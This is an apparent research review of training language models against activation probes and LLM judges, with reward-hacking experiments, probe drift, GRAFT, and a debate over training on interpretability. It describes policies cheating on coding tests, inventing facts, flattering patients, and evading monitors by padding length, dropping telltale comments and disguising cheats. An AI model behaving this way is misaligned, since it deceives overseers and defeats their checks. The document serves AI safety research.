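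Simple arithmetic explains much of why hard problems encourage cheating. In both benchmarks, code that runs earns 0.5 and code that passes the tests earns another 3. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, $q$ the share of cheating replies that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times 3, the expected rewards are

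$$R_{\text{cheat}} = 0.5 + 3(1 - \lambda q), \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3(s - \lambda f)$$

so cheating pays whenever

$$\lambda (q - f) < 1 - s$$

When the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution ($\lambda = 1$) and the monitor is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 on average. A policy that solves 35% of the problems earns 1.25 by trying honestly, as Wong and colleagues also calculate. But GRPO compares replies to the same problem, and on a problem the policy never solves, honest attempts earn only 0.2. This penalty can't deter cheating on such a problem unless the monitor is perfect.

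The general deception probe flagged 51% of cheating replies and about 10% of other replies, so cheating had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solved less than about 59% of the time. The untrained model solved about 20% of problems. The probe was therefore too weak to deter cheating even before the policy learned to evade it.

A stronger penalty reduces the reward for cheating, but it also takes more reward from honest replies that the monitor flags by mistake. In the penalty run that failed with 10% of its labels flipped, cheating replies received an average reward of 0.8 and honest failures 0.5. The researchers calculate that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

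As predicted, the policy cheated less when trained on easier problems. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs cheated on the standard problems. On an easier set, of which the untrained model solved 49%, 60% of runs cheated, and the cheating started about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of these runs barely changed the result, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the cheating.

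In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the same claim without changing the problems. Their two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, could also rewrite the tests. At first the models wrote new tests that their own code failed. They then went back to honest attempts, and after about 25 updates they returned to cheating, with tests that only printed results. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct replies could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models stopped making honest attempts sooner. This is the best evidence that scarce honest reward causes the switch. The experiment had no monitor, but the incentive would be the same with one.

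Making good answers easier to reach reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. The policy still cheated in six out of ten runs on the easier problems, perhaps because a set with an average solve rate of 49% still contains problems that the policy almost never solves. Wu and Tang also tried easier problems, and the weaker of their two models still cheated.

The same pattern appears outside coding. Wong and colleagues gave a model full reward for medical answers that matched a physician's and half reward for wrong answers that agreed with the patient's suggestion. The suggestions were right half the time, so always agreeing gave an average reward of about 0.75. Always answering correctly would have given 1, but the untrained model was right only about 25% of the time. The policy learned to agree with the patient, which was the best strategy within its reach.

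None of this depends on which model's activations a probe reads, so it should apply equally to a frozen monitor. It also supports the idea that Goodfire's policy stayed fairly honest because it could always retract a claim.

### Errors with a pattern

A policy can exploit a monitor's mistakes only if they correlate with something the policy can control, such as length or wording. To test this, Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even when the real monitors were more accurate before training.

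The simulated 70% monitor flags 70% of cheating and 30% of honest replies, so its $q - f$ is 0.40, almost the same as the probe's 0.41. The two should therefore deter cheating equally well at the start. But the probe's errors followed patterns in the replies, while the simulated errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

Length is the simplest such pattern. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues tried probes that averaged the activations over the reply or read only the last token. The policy easily evaded both as its replies grew longer, and the researchers switched to an attention probe. Averaging fails because harmless tokens dilute the score. Suppose the 40 tokens that overwrite the tests score +5 each and the rest score −1 each. In a reply of 200 tokens the average is +0.2, which is above a cutoff of zero. If the policy adds 200 harmless tokens, the average falls to −0.4, although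 the cheating hasn't changed. These probes read live activations, but averaging would dilute a frozen copy's scores in the same way.

Something similar may have happened with the judge in *Steering RL Training*. In one screening run, the replies grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, and the judge was right much less than half the time on the longest ones. In the runs where cheating emerged, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. The researchers had too few runs to be sure that the policies were evading the monitors on purpose, or even that the drop in accuracy caused the cheating.

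In the follow-up, explanations placed after the code appeared in 5% of cheating replies without a monitor and 29% with a judge. Printed test results with labels such as "Example 1" rose from 5% to 21%. Both made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating, but the correlations were only about −0.03. No single trick explains much of the judge's failure, so the policy probably combined many small ones or used others that the analysis didn't detect.

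A probe trained on very different text can avoid some of these stand-ins. Wu and Tang built theirs from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, the first sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a worker who fixes the underlying problem. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. It separated cheating from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57.

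They then lowered the reward of replies that scored above the group's average on this direction. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% with Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% with Llama. They seem to have used live activations, presumably read at the end of the reply. Their description says the prompt's last token, but all replies to one prompt share that token. This is a good result for a probe that needed no examples of the cheating, but it is only modestly better than that of an ordinary judge, which reduced cheating to 31.6% and 23.6%. The style comparison used replies from models trained without the penalty. It would have to be repeated on replies from the penalised models to show whether they had learned to cheat in ways that look less like a shortcut.

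### Replies unlike the test data

Wong and colleagues rewarded a model too heavily for detail while training it to write biographies, and the policy learned to invent facts. A hallucination probe caught 68% of replies with invented facts before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even after the researchers improved the set-up, the probe lowered the rate of invented biographies by only 9 percentage points. The probe was already weak, with an AUROC of 0.68, but the drop from 68% to 30% is a separate problem that no test on the earlier replies would have revealed.

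A second monitor doesn't necessarily help. In the first three runs with a judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. Three other judges that weren't used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same replies. The policy had moved to text that was hard for language models in general to judge, or at least for these four with the same instructions.

A judge's starting accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well it would hold up during training. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 both classified about 85% of the test replies correctly. After training with Qwen as the judge, the policy solved 12.7% of the problems honestly, compared with 19.4% with GLM.

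Whether the policy finds an exploit depends heavily on whether the probe was trained on examples of what the policy will later write. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the cheating from three finished runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. None of the repeated runs broke out into cheating. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new random seeds, but in those runs the policy's activations drifted away from the probe. That drift wouldn't have helped the policy against a probe on a frozen copy.

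The earlier benchmark used a probe-training method that suits a frozen monitor. The researchers took cheating replies from models that had already learned to cheat, ran them through the original model, and trained the probe on the resulting activations. The probe therefore learns how the original model processes text from later models, which is what a frozen monitor has to judge. To use this method, developers would first need a trial run in which the model learns to cheat, and someone would have to recognise the cheating.

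Experimenters could test this claim by labeling a sample of new replies every 20 updates and tracking the probe's accuracy on them. If unfamiliar text is the cause, accuracy should fall before the true reward does. If the true reward falls first, the cause is something else, such as a penalty that was too small from the start.

### Cheating that the text hides

Exploitation may be easier when a cheat leaves no trace in the text, but this isn't a necessary condition. In both coding benchmarks, the cheating model writes a function called run_tests() that a short program could find every time, yet the probes and judges missed many of these replies.

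Developers need probes least on tasks where a program can verify the cheating. Suppose a faulty arithmetic checker accepts a wrong answer that appears in the prompt, and the policy learns to copy it. A linear probe might separate copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but a program that compares the answer with the prompt would use less compute and never be wrong. Such tasks are still useful for studying probes because the experimenters know when the policy cheated.

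Probes are more useful when the text is ambiguous. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, on three common tests for AI agents and found cheating in 50% to 96% of the rollouts. Some models reasoned openly about hidden tests, but others copied a remembered solution instead of working the problem out. A copied solution can be correct, so its text may contain no sign of cheating.

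The researchers built probes from simple synthetic coding examples, and the probes caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed. The probes read each model's own activations, and the researchers used them only for monitoring. Goodfire suggests using them to pause a run or to find and repair a faulty environment, and says research on ways to prevent the behaviour in training is ongoing.

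It isn't clear how much of this advantage a frozen copy would keep. The copy may well recognise a solution that the policy remembers from pretraining, since both learned from the same data. It is less likely to detect a plan that the policy learned after the copy was frozen and never writes down. Experimenters could test this by running the same probe on the current policy and on older copies, using examples of cheating that a reader can't identify from the text.

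Training can also remove signs of cheating that were present at first. Without a monitor, 42% of the cheating replies in the coding benchmark contained a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient. In runs with a judge, under 6% did. Of the features that Wong and colleagues examined, these comments were the most strongly associated with the judge catching the cheating. The policy had learned to leave them out, so a frozen copy reading its replies would lose this clue too.

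### When nothing else penalises the exploit

Changing the rest of the reward can lead the policy to an exploit, as it did in the biography task. The policy earned separate scores for correctness, detail and quality, each between 0 and 1. When the scores had equal weights, it learned to write moderately detailed biographies and roughly doubled its share of correct claims, from 23% to 49%. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on detail, the policy filled its biographies with invented dates and institutions, and only 11% of its claims were correct.

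| Scores after training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum with equal weights | Sum with detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.77 |
| Trained with detail doubled | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 | 2.42 |

The sums leave out a small penalty for overly simple prose. The invented biographies would have scored slightly higher even with equal weights, so the exploit was available in both set-ups. The policy found it only when the extra weight increased the reward for each invented detail along the way. A policy can therefore train for a whole run without finding an exploit in its reward, and a small change to the reward can lead the policy to find it.

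A heavy monitor penalty can lead a policy to a new exploit. The coding policy earned 0.5 for any code that ran, whether or not it attempted the problem. Under strong penalties, a few policies stopped attempting the problem and wrote trivial programs, such as one that returned its input unchanged, because the monitor seldom flagged them. This happened in only 12 of 670 runs (two of them without any monitor), but in 40% of the runs with the heaviest penalty. That penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution.

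A probe on a frozen copy would have caught some of these collapsed policies. The program that returned its input got a cheating score of 0.03 from the live probe. Wong and colleagues report that drift had lowered this score by 0.65, so the probe would have given the same text about 0.68 on the original model's activations, well above its usual cutoff of 0.48. But another policy wrote a reply that turned into gibberish, which scored 0 even without drift, so a probe on a frozen copy would not have flagged it.

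Wong and colleagues found that monitors suppressed cheating only when they strongly influenced the reward, but that stronger influence went with more drift. A frozen copy removes the effect of drift on the score, so developers could perhaps use heavier penalties. They would still need other parts of the reward to rule out gibberish and non-answers, much as multiplying by an exact check stopped the Countdown policy from collapsing.

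### GRAFT

Penalising one form of cheating can also lead a policy to cheat in a way that isn't penalised. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve Countdown puzzles by writing two functions, a solution and a test of it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that each number is used once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. Their monitor, a simple program that read no activations, flagged only the tests that always pass.

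Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of its replies and deleted the check in 1.6%. After training with a penalty, it never wrote a test that always passes, but it deleted the check in about 26% of its replies. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two groups of new neurons to the model. An unflagged reply updates both groups, while a flagged reply updates only the second, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the second group, which ideally removes the cheating.

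During training, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of its replies. After the researchers deleted the second group of neurons, every kind of cheating was close to zero, and the model's puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they instead trained both groups on every reply and then deleted the second, the model still cheated in about 22% of its replies. The gain therefore depends on training separate neurons on the flagged replies.

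GRAFT probably worked here because it left the obvious cheat fully rewarded. The policy had little to gain from a subtler one, so cheats that the monitor couldn't detect never spread. This can't be the whole explanation, since in some of the smaller experiments the policy used undetectable cheats throughout training and GRAFT still removed most of them.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way around the problem that monitors which are useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating. The method often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did, and it can fail if the policy comes to cheat on everything, because no honest solutions remain to learn from. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the largest model had 8 billion parameters and the monitors had simple, known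 blind spots.

A frozen probe could do the flagging in GRAFT, but Ward and colleagues didn't test any activation probe in that role. GRAFT also needs a separate reward for the task, so it couldn't replace a probe like Goodfire's, whose score is the reward for a good correction. It could help a developer who wants to stop cheating on code, where tests supply the reward.

### Refreshing the copy or the probe

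Developers can refresh a frozen monitor by loading newer weights into the copy, retraining the probe, or both. These changes have different effects, and none of the coding studies tried either during a run. Results from other studies conflict on whether updating helps. A fixed confidence score led to an exploit and one that changed with the policy didn't, but Fel and colleagues got better results from a fixed probe on a fixed copy than from probes they kept updating.

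Retraining only the probe looks promising. The closest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained a probe on cheating from earlier runs and used it to suppress the same behaviour in later ones. Retraining the probe within a run would require fresh labels. In the benchmark, the real tests identified cheating automatically, but most developers who need a probe have no such test.

Loading newer weights into the frozen copy is riskier if the probe stays the same. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, penalties from a very sensitive live probe kept the policy from cheating at all, and its replies looked normal. But its activations had drifted, and the share of stored cheating examples that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. If developers had loaded this policy as the new copy and kept the old probe, their monitor would have missed about half of such cheating. The live penalty may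 have caused much of this drift, so a policy trained with a frozen copy might drift less. Even so, retraining the probe whenever the copy changes makes sense.

An experiment could separate the two effects by training four sets of policies, one for each combination of a fixed or refreshed copy and a fixed or retrained probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy used only a refreshed copy in their Countdown runs.

Policies found both the coding loophole and the exploit in the confidence score within about 100 updates, so developers who refreshed the monitor only every few hundred updates would usually do so after the policy had found an exploit.

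## Whether the probe can still be trusted after training

After training, developers still have to check whether the policy lies, cheats or invents facts. They could run the reward probe on the policy's own activations or train a new probe. Knowing whether the policy exploited the reward isn't enough to tell them whether either approach works.

Suppose a probe on a frozen copy gives false claims a raw score of +2 and true claims −2, and developers flag everything above zero. Training on this score cuts the share of false claims from 20% to 5%. The policy's activations also drift during training, so the same probe scores every claim 3 points lower on the policy than on the copy. On the policy, false claims now score −1 and true claims −5, so the probe flags nothing, even though the reward from the copy was correct throughout.

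Now suppose the activations hardly drift, but the policy learns to attach an invented citation to each false claim, which fools the copy. The probe still does as well as ever on labelled replies that developers saved before training, but it misses most of the false claims in the policy's new replies.

To tell these cases apart, developers can first measure the probe's accuracy on saved replies, using the frozen copy's activations, and then vary the test. The labels have to come from a source other than the probe.

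| Variation | What a large drop in accuracy indicates |
|---|---|
| Same probe and saved replies, but the trained policy's activations | The policy's activations have drifted |
| Same probe and frozen copy, but the policy's new replies | The policy now writes text that the probe misjudges |
| Same saved replies, but a new probe on the trained policy's activations | The policy no longer represents the property in a form that this kind of probe can read |

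### Carrying a probe from one checkpoint to another

Goodfire's reward probes did about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's. Most other measurements come from ordinary training, in which no probe supplied the reward.

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a correctness probe on the weaker of their two Countdown checkpoints and ran it on the stronger one. Its AUROC was 0.953, only 0.029 below that of a probe trained on the stronger checkpoint. But the reward in training between the two checkpoints came from the exact checker, so the policy gained nothing by fooling a probe. When a probe supplied the reward, the policy learned to get almost perfect scores with wrong answers. A small drop in AUROC between checkpoints therefore doesn't show that a probe will stay accurate when the policy is trained on its score.

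Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on two open models, updated the models in various routine ways and ran the probes unchanged. Compressing the weights to fewer bits had little effect. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037, and 43% of the tests showed a loss of at least 0.05. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and probes related to refusal the least. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes that read the model's replies and by 0.03 for those that read prompts. The larger drop is a concern for lie detectors, which have to read replies.

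Most of this loss came from drift. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of it, so the information was still in the activations. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It involves running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. Developers with a frozen copy already have the old model this requires. The map fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, although a case counted as fixed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

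A probe's false-alarm rate can also rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released update. In the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. The probes would have met Duan's criteria in all 18. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. Mapping the new activations to the old ones was less reliable. With one of the two ways of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate remained off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

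### How far training moves the activations

The amount of drift is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to the models' instruction-tuned and distilled successors (a distilled model learns from text written by a stronger one). The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation may have been in directions the probes don't measure.

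Reinforcement learning may move activations less than fine-tuning does. Tsatsos also found that models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. He warns that models which barely changed can't show whether probes survive reinforcement learning in general. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a larger change using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The overlap between the features active before and after training fell from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest changes were in the late layers, so a probe on a middle layer may stay reliable for longer.

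When developers freeze the copy probably matters too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes across the training stages of the open model Olmo. The probe's direction was nearly the same after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final model, with cosines of at least 0.998. The cosine between these directions and the base model's was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. A probe fitted after fine-tuning would therefore be more likely to work on the final policy than one fitted to the base model.

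New probes usually work well after a model has been trained further. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that new truth probes made fewer errors on fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model's accuracy at recalling information from its context fell from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 updates of reinforcement learning on code, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. The information seems to have remained in the activations even as the model got worse at using it.

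*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), however, reports that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Under one training objective, new probes also lost accuracy because the training had removed the information they were meant to find. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones can't restore that information.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained models on programming tasks where the best strategy was to copy the expected test result into the code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the AUROC of general deception probes on this cheating fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. New probes fitted to general examples of deception failed too, but a probe fitted to examples of the cheating itself still reached 1.00. The models apparently still represented the cheating,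 but no longer as deception, which is consistent with their greater willingness after training to call it acceptable.

A frozen copy has an advantage here because it would keep the original association between copying test results and deception. But when Taufeeque and colleagues added a probe penalty to the reward, some policies learned to present the cheating as a sensible engineering decision. Those explanations got low deception scores even on the original model's activations, so a probe on a frozen copy would have missed the cheating.

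### The case for a held-out detector

Few people dispute that developers need some way to find misbehaviour that looks fine from the outside. The argument for keeping a detector out of training combines this with Yudkowsky's point that optimising against a detector rewards hidden misbehaviour as well as honesty. If the detector flags nothing after such training, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

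Suppose developers think it equally likely that training removed a policy's lying or merely hid it, and that a detector not used in training passes 95% of honest policies and 10% of lying ones. If the policy passes, the probability that it is honest rises to $0.95/(0.95+0.10)$, or about 90%. If training has made lying policies pass 95% of the time too, the probability stays at 50% and the test provides no evidence of honesty.

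The disputed premise is that other detectors fail along with the one used in training. If a held-out detector misses 60% of the policies that learned to fool the reward probe, a negative result from it raises the chance that a policy is honest to only 61%. Wong and colleagues found this kind of failure on coding tasks, where three judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that was.

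Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, drew the strictest conclusion in 2025, when he called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". In his description, an AI produces an output X by a method M, which people can study with a technique T. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes his rule: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." In his view, people use T to find out that a model is misbehaving, and if they train on T, they lose that ability in exactly the cases where they need it most.

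This rule doesn't clearly cover a frozen copy. The probe reads an old network's activations on the policy's text, so in a sense the developers are training on X and using T only to grade it. The policy gets no reward for hiding M. But Mowshowitz's reason still applies if the developers want to use the same probe to check the policy after training. If the policy learns to write text that fools the probe on the copy, that text may also fool the probe on the policy itself, especially if the policy's activations haven't drifted much from the copy's.

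*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether new probes still work after much harsher training, which backpropagated through probes on the live activations of models that complied with harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the training loss reached zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless replies had both moved across the probe's boundary, so the old probe was useless. A new linear probe still separated the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models.

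This is good evidence that training on one probe need not ruin all of them. It is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch a new exploit, because the main test used labelled examples from the same public dataset as the probe's training, not replies written by the trained policy. In one case, a trained model was asked how to make a bomb and gave a harmless recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a probe that reacts to the word could also miss harmful instructions that avoid it.

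Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a narrower version of the rule, under which developers may train against one measure of misbehaviour if they hold back another and don't train on anything remotely similar to it. This allows much that Mowshowitz forbids, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Two detectors might miss the same lies from the start, or they might miss different lies at first and then both get worse during training against one of them. Testing both detectors before training would reveal only the first problem.

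Running the reward probe on the policy instead of the frozen copy in the final test does not make the probe held out by Kokotajlo's standard, because it still has the same labels and the same direction. A probe trained with different labels on another model would be a better final test, and a person who checks claims against sources would be better still.

### Neel Nanda's case for research, and his worry about retraining

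Nanda argues that researchers should study training on internals before anyone bans it. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Some things may also be easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He adds that interpretability is not yet proven as a final test, and that no existing lie detector is good enough for him to trust.

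The results on live activations partly support this last point. New dishonesty probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data they were trained on, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The MASK score on the original model was 0.73, so the detector was already poor before training, and training made it only slightly worse.

One critic replied that AI companies will adopt a useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily run experiments to test for this and should make them a priority, but that they would also have to show that the tool that broke was worth having. This seems right, but a company could deploy a model well before anyone publishes such an experiment.

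His main technical worry is that developers will retrain the probe repeatedly, say every 100 steps. A fixed probe puts pressure on one direction, and developers can probably find the property again with a new probe afterwards. If they replace the probe each time the policy evades it, training may eventually favour a policy that no probe can read. He acknowledges that retraining would probably also make the method more effective. The experiments on live activations support this, since harmful behaviour fell only when the researchers kept updating the probes.

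Those experiments also tested this worry directly by fitting a new probe from scratch after every update. At the best layer, the final AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90, close to the original. Some later layers became harder to probe, but only under this kind of retraining. The runs rule out a collapse within 50 updates, but they were too short to rule out a slower one.

A frozen copy removes most of the pressure that Nanda describes. If developers refit the probe but keep the copy, the policy gets no reward for changing how it represents a reply, however often they refit. Training puts pressure on the text instead, and a long series of refits might select for lies that are hard to detect from text at all.

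A fixed probe failed badly on live activations, yet Fel and colleagues got their best results with a fixed probe. Part of the explanation is that their probe read a frozen copy, so the policy couldn't escape it by shifting its own activations.

### Training with some tools and testing with others

In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, co-founder Tom McGrath suggests deciding in advance which tools to use during training and which to save for a thorough test before release. Training would use methods that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. The test would use methods that need more, which could include activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. This division also saves compute, because a training tool has to run on an enormous amount of text, whereas the final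 test needs to run only once.

McGrath acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions. The most successful ones so far assume that activations are sums of a limited number of directions, each representing a concept. If training leads a policy to represent its lies in a way that breaks this assumption, several apparently different tools could fail at once. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they are more flexible, but he calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

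Rewarding the policy through a frozen copy and testing its live activations with another tool would strengthen this division. The reward would not favour activations that break the shared assumption, though drift might still break it by accident. Misleading text would remain a problem. If the policy has learned a style that makes false claims look well supported, that style may also mislead an oracle reading the policy's activations, unless the policy also represents the claim as false. If the policy represents its false claim as true, only checking the claim against the outside world will help.

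### Keeping the reward away from beliefs

Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but he defends a different design based on the human brain. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to the contents of their beliefs. He argues that this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to predict the world better, while reward changes what people want. The reward can therefore depend on a belief without training the belief to look different.

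A frozen copy resembles Byrnes's design in that the reward can't change the network the probe reads. But unlike a frozen copy, the part of his design that forms beliefs keeps learning about the world and guides the agent's plans. With a frozen copy, the policy still chooses the words, and the reward updates all of the policy's weights, including whatever it uses to represent what is true. Protecting beliefs in Byrnes's sense would mean keeping the reward away from part of the policy itself. A reply to his post suggested gradient routing, the approach behind GRAFT, but nobody knows whether a language model has separate parameters for beliefs and desires.

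Byrnes also corrected his argument about a week later. Suppose an agent has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. Partly successful versions of that plan could also earn some reward and lead the agent to it step by step. The same correction applies to a frozen monitor, with misleading replies in place of plans.

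### Whether the feature or the misbehaviour gives way

Another contributor to the debate, writing in July 2026, rejects a blanket rule for or against training on probes. The contributor would instead ask developers for a good reason to expect the feature that a probe relies on to withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour does. If a policy avoids being shut down because this helps with almost any goal, the habit will be hard to remove, and a linear probe will probably fail first. A shallow bad habit early in training might disappear before the policy finds any way to hide it. The contributor doubts that many people who train on probes have such a reason.

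Nanda similarly says that training tends to take the path of least resistance. An intervention doesn't have to be unbreakable if behaving well is easier for the model than breaking it. Whether a probe on live activations stays reliable depends partly on how much the policy can disguise a feature without harming its own reasoning. A policy that needs an accurate representation of the truth to answer questions well can't change that representation freely, but it may still be able to change it enough that a fixed probe no longer detects it.

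With a frozen copy, only the connection between text and feature can break. Developers can test that connection before training by asking people or other models to write false replies that score well on the copy. If such replies are easy to write, the policy may well find them too, even if the probe works well on live activations.
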